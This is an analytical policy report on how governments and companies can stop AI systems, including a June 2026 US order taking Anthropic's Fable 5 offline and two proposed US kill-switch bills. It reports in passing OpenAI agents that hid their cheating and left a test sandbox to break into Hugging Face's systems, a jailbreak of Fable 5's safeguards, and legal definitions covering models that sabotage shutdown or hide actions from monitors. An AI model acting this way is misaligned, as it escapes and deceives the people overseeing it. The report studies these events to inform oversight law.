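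The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use consumer-protection law to make a company delete a model. It found that Everalbum, a photo app, had trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent, and in 2021 it ordered the company to delete both the model and the underlying face data. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, agreed in 2024 to delete its face-recognition models and to stop using the technology in its shops for five years. Rite Aid may use face recognition again when the ban expires, while Everalbum would have had to build a new model from lawfully collected data. For such an order, the FTC needs evidence that a company treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, which takes time to gather, and the company can dispute the order in court. Perez sees a weakness in both orders because the FTC relies on the company's sworn statement that it has deleted the model, which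 outsiders can't readily check.

Courts can also order a stop at the request of a private claimant. People who think a training run is dangerous can therefore ask a judge to halt it instead of halting it themselves. They would need a legal claim of their own. To get an order before trial, they would also have to show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm, and the judge would weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% would probably fail that test, even though a risk that high is good reason to worry. The losing side can appeal, and the judge can change or lift the order later.

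A company can also obey a court order grudgingly. When a court told Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and showed users a warning screen meant to deter them. The court held Apple in contempt. A judge who ordered an AI developer to restrict a model would need a way to detect such evasion, and the developer would know far more about the model than the judge.

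Individual states have more power over AI in products that need a permit. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Frontier models need no such permit, but California requires their developers to report serious safety incidents, and New York will from January 2027. If someone's life is in imminent danger, developers must notify an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the official who receives the report the power to stop the model.

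### Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea appears to have the broadest emergency power. The head of any central government agency can tell a developer, provider or user of an AI service to activate an "emergency shutdown" if that is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. The article does not specify who judges whether the cause is good, or when the service may resume. It also does not require anyone to build a shutdown mechanism; the science minister may only recommend one. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every agency holds it and no organisation exists to carry it out. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

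Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or if the circumstances are serious. Providers must also stop their systems from producing illegal content as soon as they discover it. Since July 2026, providers of human-like chatbots have had to limit or stop the service if they find a major security threat, and to keep the records. A provider that objects would have to use China's general procedures for challenging official decisions. The main purpose of these powers is to control information, so they would be easier to use against a chatbot that spreads banned political material than against a model that has developed an undetected ability to break into power stations.

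The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so British authorities depend on general law. The Information Commissioner, for example, can order a company to stop processing personal data, and the company can appeal to a tribunal. Courts can also act quickly, even against unidentified people. In 2011 an English judge ordered unknown defendants to stop spreading intimate pictures from a woman's missing phone. Such an order could help a company in Hugging Face's position in July, but only if it reached someone who could obey it.

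### What AI laws leave out

Perez surveyed forty AI-governance documents and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. These are the EU AI Act, the two Korean laws, China's rules on generative AI and on human-like chatbots, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law makes a company withdraw a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that mark content as AI-generated, which has little to do with danger. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

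Of the seven, only the EU AI Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system while it is running. The other four provide for suspending a service or restricting its use. None of the forty documents covers the servers an agent runs on, their chips or their power supply. An agent can also spread its work across several companies. If the model's developer cuts off the agent's access, instructions it has already sent may still take effect, and if the customer shuts down its own server, someone may restart the program elsewhere. None of the documents requires a coordinated halt at several of these points or specifies who may approve a restart.

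The figure of seven out of forty depends on what Perez chose to count. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws about companion chatbots. Another nine are technical standards or companies' own commitments, which would rarely contain a legal power to stop anything. He also left out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and his list does not include the general export and consumer laws that American officials have used. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI laws seldom provide for stopping AI, but it understates what governments can do.

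### What has stopped AI systems in practice

Perez found that nothing stopped the AI in 972 of 1,213 harmful incidents, or roughly 80%, based on reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified the cases under rules he had written, without access to the other's answers. Perez decided some of the disputed cases himself and settled the rest by fixed rules.

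The 80% figure depends on a strict definition of a stop, which excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez did not count this as a stop, but he did count Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after a car had killed a pedestrian. Another coder could reasonably have treated the two cases alike. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses many systems that somebody switched off in time.

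Of the 241 systems that stopped, companies stopped 110, including 34 that platforms or cloud providers cut off and 76 that companies withdrew. Public authorities stopped 99, of which government agencies stopped 58 and courts 41. The remaining 32 stopped because of an automatic cutoff inside the system, which is the closest to the popular idea of a kill switch. The classification had no category for outsiders who forced a stop without authority, so these counts don't measure how often that happened.

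Perez asked whether anyone could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. He found no case in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 cases a stop was available and nobody used it. The other 632 had a gap, which Perez called legal if the technology for a stop existed but nobody had the authority to require its use, and technical if the means had yet to be invented. His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors and racial bias for years, but no institution was responsible for suspending it.

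| | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Type of system** | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

If these figures are right, new legal powers would help most against fraud, deepfakes and biased software. They would help less with agents, because an official could order a stop that nobody knew how to carry out. But the evidence on agents is thin. Of the 30 agents in the table that had no technical means of being stopped, 15 were vehicles and 8 were robots. Only 6 were software agents like the ones OpenAI lost control of.

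The finding that legal gaps outnumber technical ones also depends partly on how Perez defined a legal gap. He told the models to count harm from AI-generated content that spreads through online platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that there was no duty to take the material down. He acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, which would be a reason to call the gap technical. Legal gaps make up 80% of all 632 cases. Perez calculates that this share would fall to 68% if he reclassified the disputed cases that his rule had settled. But both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases, and counting all of those as technical would cut the share to about 41%.

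The models are another source of error. Before Perez resolved the differences between them, their answers matched in 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases where their answers matched, and changed 5. The claim that most harmful systems in the database kept running is more reliable, because Perez chose the answer that weakened his argument when he had no other way to settle a disagreement. Choosing the opposite answers would have raised the share of systems without a stop to about 86%.

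### How regulators ground an aircraft

Governments have a much more settled power to stop dangerous machines in aviation. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, a few months after another crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the model on 11 March, European regulators followed a day later, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted on 13 March. Its emergency order took effect at once and barred American airlines from flying the model, but let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The FAA did not have to ask a court first or establish the cause of the crashes. Anyone who objected could challenge the order afterwards.

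The FAA lifted its grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020 and listed the corrections each plane needed before it could fly again. Boeing had changed the flight software by then, and pilots needed new training. The FAA had taken a similar approach in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents until airlines had modified the batteries. In both cases, the planes could fly again once the danger had been removed and the FAA had approved the repair. The FAA did not set a return date in advance or require the accident investigation to finish first.

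Even when a government has the power to halt an industry, a court may block an order that is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the halt because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced the order with another that had the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt. Meanwhile, drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies eventually went bankrupt. If a government halted all frontier AI training because of an accident at one laboratory, it could expect the other laboratories to raise the same objection. It would need evidence that they shared the fault, as all 737 MAX aircraft shared the same flight software.

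AI regulators are further from having that evidence than the FAA was. The FAA certifies each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and airlines employ engineers who can question the manufacturer's account. Companies that use AI models usually can't inspect them, and regulators have only begun to learn how, so both depend largely on what the developer tells them. A similar power over AI would therefore require inspectors with access to models before an emergency, as well as an official who could sign the order.

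## What happened when the US government forced a model offline in June 2026?

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it. The officials behind the order gave the public almost no reasons for it, so the case tests whether a shutdown decision is legitimate simply because a government makes it.

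### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It released Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, the same day, but only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that weeks of earlier tests with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations found no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had given the government notice of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

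On Thursday, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because cyberattacks could endanger the financial system. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

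Accounts of what followed differ. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying a report by Politico, describes about 24 hours of talks in which Bessent, the Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House cyber director Sean Cairncross tried to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and would say only that the models posed a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if officials spent hours asking for a withdrawal without explaining what worried them.

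Anthropic kept the models running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Lutnick. He required the company to obtain a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut everyone off.

### An unpublished letter

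The Commerce Department did not publish Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, explained how to apply for a licence, and kept the restriction in force until further notice. He cited export laws but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

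The law firm Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, found two legal grounds for the order in the letter, although Perez describes its legal basis as unstated. The first is a 2018 statute that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not give the facts that justified using these powers.

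Neither power fits the order well. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the regulation concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, whereas Lutnick restricted every foreign national. A Canadian programmer needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Mayer Brown adds that customers use these models over the internet and never receive a copy. The department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it does not have that authority yet. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

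Letters of this kind are an established tool, which officials normally use privately to restrict dealings with specific parties, for example over weapons of mass destruction. Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries about officials making policy letter by letter. When a department writes a regulation, it normally publishes a draft and lets the people affected comment. A series of private orders can come to function like a regulation without giving anyone a chance to comment.

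### Was the evidence good enough?

Lutnick gave his main public explanation only after the order had ended. According to Bove (2026), he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Unnamed officials had been more specific. One told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, and that developers of any model that did would have to go through the administration first. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

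Concern about China may also have played a part. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons. Hoefer cautions that only one source claimed a China-linked group had got into Mythos, and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws. According to the company's 12 June account, this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write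 the same exploit.

These results come from an interested party, though they have some outside support. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software ask every day. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department itself, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and found both versions extraordinarily strong.

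If Amazon's report was the whole case, it was a weak reason to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people. Officials may have had intelligence they could not share. They may also have feared that people who had got round the safeguards in two days would soon find a more dangerous way around them. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models addresses the demonstration better than it addresses that fear. But officials never explained any such evidence or fear in public, so outsiders can't give them credit for it.

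Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over each narrow one would in effect halt all new releases. The company still believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

A developer can think an order is wrong and still have good reason to comply first and argue later. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi denied that there had been any jailbreak, but thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked. He argued that the White House needs to be able to make such a demand for a good reason, and that it deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. A developer can reasonably accept a few days' interruption on trust because a short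 withdrawal is easy to reverse, but officials should still share their evidence once the model is offline.

### How the models returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

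On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter letting certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. He also allowed access for the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's. He did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about what it could do. The government lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

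Perez praises this staged return because each step required evidence first, but nobody had published the conditions for a return in advance. By the end, besides blocking one technique, Anthropic had promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable future models, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to supply staff and computing power for government testing. Anthropic presents these promises partly as a continuation of earlier work with the government. It may have made them gladly, but it was in a poor position to refuse while its main product was offline.

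### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. It had shown the government what the model could do, and at the government's request it gave access first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. The wider release followed in July. Perez writes that OpenAI complied under protest. In its announcement, which Mondaq quotes without naming the company, OpenAI was more diplomatic, calling the arrangement a "short-term step" towards broader availability.

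Officials did not need export law this time. According to Perez, their leverage came from voluntary testing agreements, the first of which dated from August 2024. This kind of delay does less damage than a recall, because customers don't lose a model they already use in their work. It is also harder to challenge, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest in court and the public has no document to read.

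OpenAI's agreement was legally voluntary, but it came two weeks after the government forced a rival's models offline. Executive Order 14409 had described early government access to models as optional. After the June order, one person told Axios that the country now had a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not dare to defy the White House. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had its own reasons to worry about cyberattacks, so outsiders can't tell how much fear of the government influenced its decision.

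### Does public office make the order legitimate?

Lutnick had a better claim to decide than anyone at Anthropic, at least where other people's safety was concerned. He answered to an elected president. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public weeks earlier, with a valuation above $900 billion, so it had a large financial interest in its new model being seen as safe. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) describes the choice as between trusting firms with huge commercial incentives and letting governments make high-stakes decisions in secret.

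Lutnick may use only the powers that Congress has given his department, however, and several lawyers doubt that those powers cover this order. If they don't, he lacked the authority to issue it, even though he had the means to make Anthropic obey. A court could have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the order went beyond export law. The government lifted the restrictions a week later.

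The procedure was poor even for an emergency. Anthropic got telephone calls before the order. It says that officials described their evidence only verbally, so it had to work out which report had alarmed them. Its official remedy afterwards was to ask the same department for a licence. Airlines could at least read the order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, see that it applied to all of them and challenge it.

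A government can be the right body to make a decision and still make it badly. Estlund argues that the right kind of procedure makes even a mistaken decision binding, but a procedure with a 90-minute deadline, no written evidence and no independent review does not meet that standard. Anthropic still had good reason to obey, whether or not Lutnick had the right to give the order, because regulation would be impossible if each company decided for itself which orders were valid.

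### The Defense Department dispute

Secret orders also create a risk of abuse. An official who can stop a model at once, without giving reasons, can use that power to punish its developer for something else. Developers know this, so they may give way on unrelated matters before anyone threatens them. This concern is not merely speculative, because the same administration had already been in court over its treatment of the same company.

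American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare by itself, and argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

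The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what happened next. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that he was designating it a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, even on unrelated work.

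The government argued that elected leaders must control the armed forces. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". Officials feared that Claude might refuse to work during an operation and that people might die as a result. They pointed out that it had already refused some requests at a public health agency, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned its use in a military operation. When Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington for temporary relief in April, the judges sided with the government. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

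That is a strong argument for letting the Defense Department choose another supplier. Anthropic did not dispute the department's right to make military decisions and offered to help it switch. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors. Anthropic's refusal to sell its product for two purposes gave it no veto over a customer that could buy elsewhere. The department's freedom to switch suppliers also does not explain why its contractors had to cut all ties with Anthropic.

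The Californian court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. After Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements, an official set out the government's stated reasons in a four-page memo, counting Anthropic's increasingly "hostile" manner in the press as part of the danger. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable model. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the same official was still negotiating with Anthropic and told its chief executive that the two sides were "very close".

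Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and on 25 September the Washington appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The first statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the second covers "any person", and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. Two lawyers' summaries show that the two courts read the same events differently. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought Hegseth was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy, and treated his failure to follow the required procedure as a harmless error. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under the second statute too.

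In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

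Nothing public shows that the June order was another act of retaliation. Amazon's warning came first, other departments took the lead, and officials lifted the restrictions within three weeks. The government had also been holding friendly talks with Anthropic about Mythos since April. But the public has to take officials' motives on trust, because the order ended before a lawsuit was likely to bring out the government's records. In the Defense Department case, Anthropic saw some of the department's documents only after it sued, and they helped it win in California.

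A defender of emergency powers could argue that they all invite abuse, but that without one, the company selling a dangerous model decides what to do about it. Officials also have a fair reason for some secrecy, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. These points support a power to act quickly, but officials can use such a power without hiding their evidence from the company or a judge. The June order looked arbitrary because it lacked any such check.

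The ruling in Washington could also discourage developers from restricting their own models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government might now use the second statute against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do. Anthropic similarly told the court that companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government penalised Anthropic in February for limiting a model, then in June for being too slow to limit one.

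## Should lawmakers create a shutdown power, and what should limit it?

The June order showed that American officials can take a frontier model offline without any law written for the purpose. If Congress passes nothing, officials can keep using export rules and private phone calls. A shutdown law could therefore restrain them as well as empower them, depending on what they have to show before they act and who can overrule them afterwards. Two bills in the House of Representatives would create such a power, but they would give it to different departments and differ even more in the limits they set.

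### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its own models were the source of the Hugging Face break-in. The Turkish news agency Anadolu notes that the company would carry out the order itself and officials would get no direct access to its servers.

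The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to outsiders, for example through an online service, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

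If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a new model is exempt at first, however dangerous it is, because it earned nothing the year before. On that reading, the bill could not have covered Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, until 2027 at the earliest. If the test instead counts everything a company earns from its large AI systems, the leading developers would probably meet it already. Homeland Security could settle which reading applies, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after.

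The secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. A system causes one if it sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, or does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Loss of control also counts, which the bill defines loosely as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are serious, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but the definition would also cover a customer-service chatbot that had learned to end difficult conversations early.

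None of this counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. The exemption is sensible because companies would have a reason to test less if alarming results could trigger a shutdown.

Any order must be proportionate to the incident. The secretary must first consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but does not need their agreement. Homeland Security must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to build in a series of milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. The department does not have to adopt these measures, though the last could matter a great deal to a hospital that had built its scheduling around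 the model.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. This requirement is stricter than the FTC's practice of accepting a sworn statement that a company has deleted a model. Fines, which require notice and a chance for a hearing, can reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders.

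The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for the court's decision, no expiry date for the order and no conditions for switching the system back on.

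Congress had not voted on the bill by early December 2026. PRIA's legislative tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, listed 12 cosponsors in October, two of them Republicans. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive on 3 January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it.

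Lieu will be in a stronger position then, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. But President Trump can veto what they pass, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law. Members also disagree about whether federal rules should override state rules. In September, when the Republican senator John Kennedy was preparing his own kill-switch bill, the Democratic senator Mark Warner predicted that Congress would not act without a crisis. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," he said, according to AP, as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

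### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

The incident that prompted the AI Kill Switch Act may fall outside it. OpenAI's agents hid their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and broke into another company's computers, which nobody had intended. Either fact could make this a covered incident if it had happened in ordinary use. But OpenAI described the break-in as part of "an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so its lawyers could argue that everything the agents did was part of a structured test.

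Homeland Security could reasonably reply that, for legal purposes, the test ended when the agents left the sandbox. The AI Kill Switch Act defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's live systems were not a controlled environment. But the bill also refers to "other structured testing", which it does not define and which need not take place in a controlled environment, so a judge could decide either way.

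To be covered, a company must also offer the technology to others, but OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for the break-in. Anadolu reported that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI did offer that one to customers. But it was too new to have earned anything in 2025, so it would pass the revenue test only if the test also counts revenue from OpenAI's other models. The German broadcaster DW concluded more broadly that this kind of kill switch would not stop a product still in testing.

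Homeland Security could fix only part of this alone. Roll Call reported that the agency writing the rules would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, but the text lets it redefine only the companies and models. Officials could therefore extend the law to unreleased models, but only Congress could change the exemption for testing.

If the bill had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the break-in after connecting it to its test runs on 20 July. By the deadline of 4 August, it had already ended all use of the main model and had found and shut down another version from the same family, so a shutdown order would have come too late to stop anything. The duty to verify would have been more useful, because inspectors might have found the other version before OpenAI did on 29 July. A law meant for agents that can move across the internet in minutes needs a much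 shorter reporting deadline, such as the 24 hours California allows when someone's life is in imminent danger.

### The FRONTIER Act

The rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would cover more of a company's activity. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, including an unreleased model on a company's own servers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a model can qualify even if it has earned no revenue.

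The secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of several ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. Unlike Lieu's bill, this one lets officials act before the harm, but the harm they must foresee is much larger. The Hugging Face break-in might have met the test while the agents were loose. Officials would have had to make the plausible but far from obvious argument that models able to break into one well-defended company could soon do $1 billion of damage elsewhere.

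The bill requires reports in more cases than it allows shutdowns. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, reads the duty to report "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, even without evidence of harm. The post's author claims no legal training, but the reading fits the summary. On that reading, the government would learn of many escapes it had no power to act on, which is reasonable if it uses the reports to work out which escapes are dangerous.

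An order under the FRONTIER Act comes in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lapses within 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. The developer can request a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and there the government must hand over the information it relied on and show that the evidence is adequate. A final order requires written findings and lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts.

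| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who gives the order** | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| **Trigger** | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| **Models in testing** | Exempts incidents during structured testing | Covers development and internal use |
| **Reasons** | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Written basis for the company, and a copy for Congress within three days |
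| **Court review** | Available at once, with no timetable | Generally barred until the final order, then expedited |
| **Expiry** | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| **Restart** | No stated conditions | Conditions stated in the order |
| **Maximum penalty** | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and prison for wilful violations |

The two bills would have applied differently to the June order. Amazon's researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards while testing them, and the model had not pursued any goal of its own, so Lieu's bill would probably have given officials no power to act. It would not have stopped them either, because it leaves export controls untouched. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could have found that Fable 5 might help someone develop a cyber weapon only if that help was "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic's main defence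 was that weaker public models found the same flaws. The hearing would have addressed that claim, and the government would have presented its evidence.

### Other ways to write the power

In 2024, California's legislature tried to require a shutdown capability through SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed to be capable of a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. The requirement didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded, because developers could not have shut those down. SB 1047 covered models in training, as the FRONTIER Act does, but it gave no official an emergency power to order a shutdown. Instead, developers would have had to write down in advance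 when they would shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models caused harm. The Hugging Face break-in weakens the first objection, because the danger came from a highly capable model that nobody had deployed. The second is still partly valid, because all these bills rely on the cost or scale of training, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability for less.

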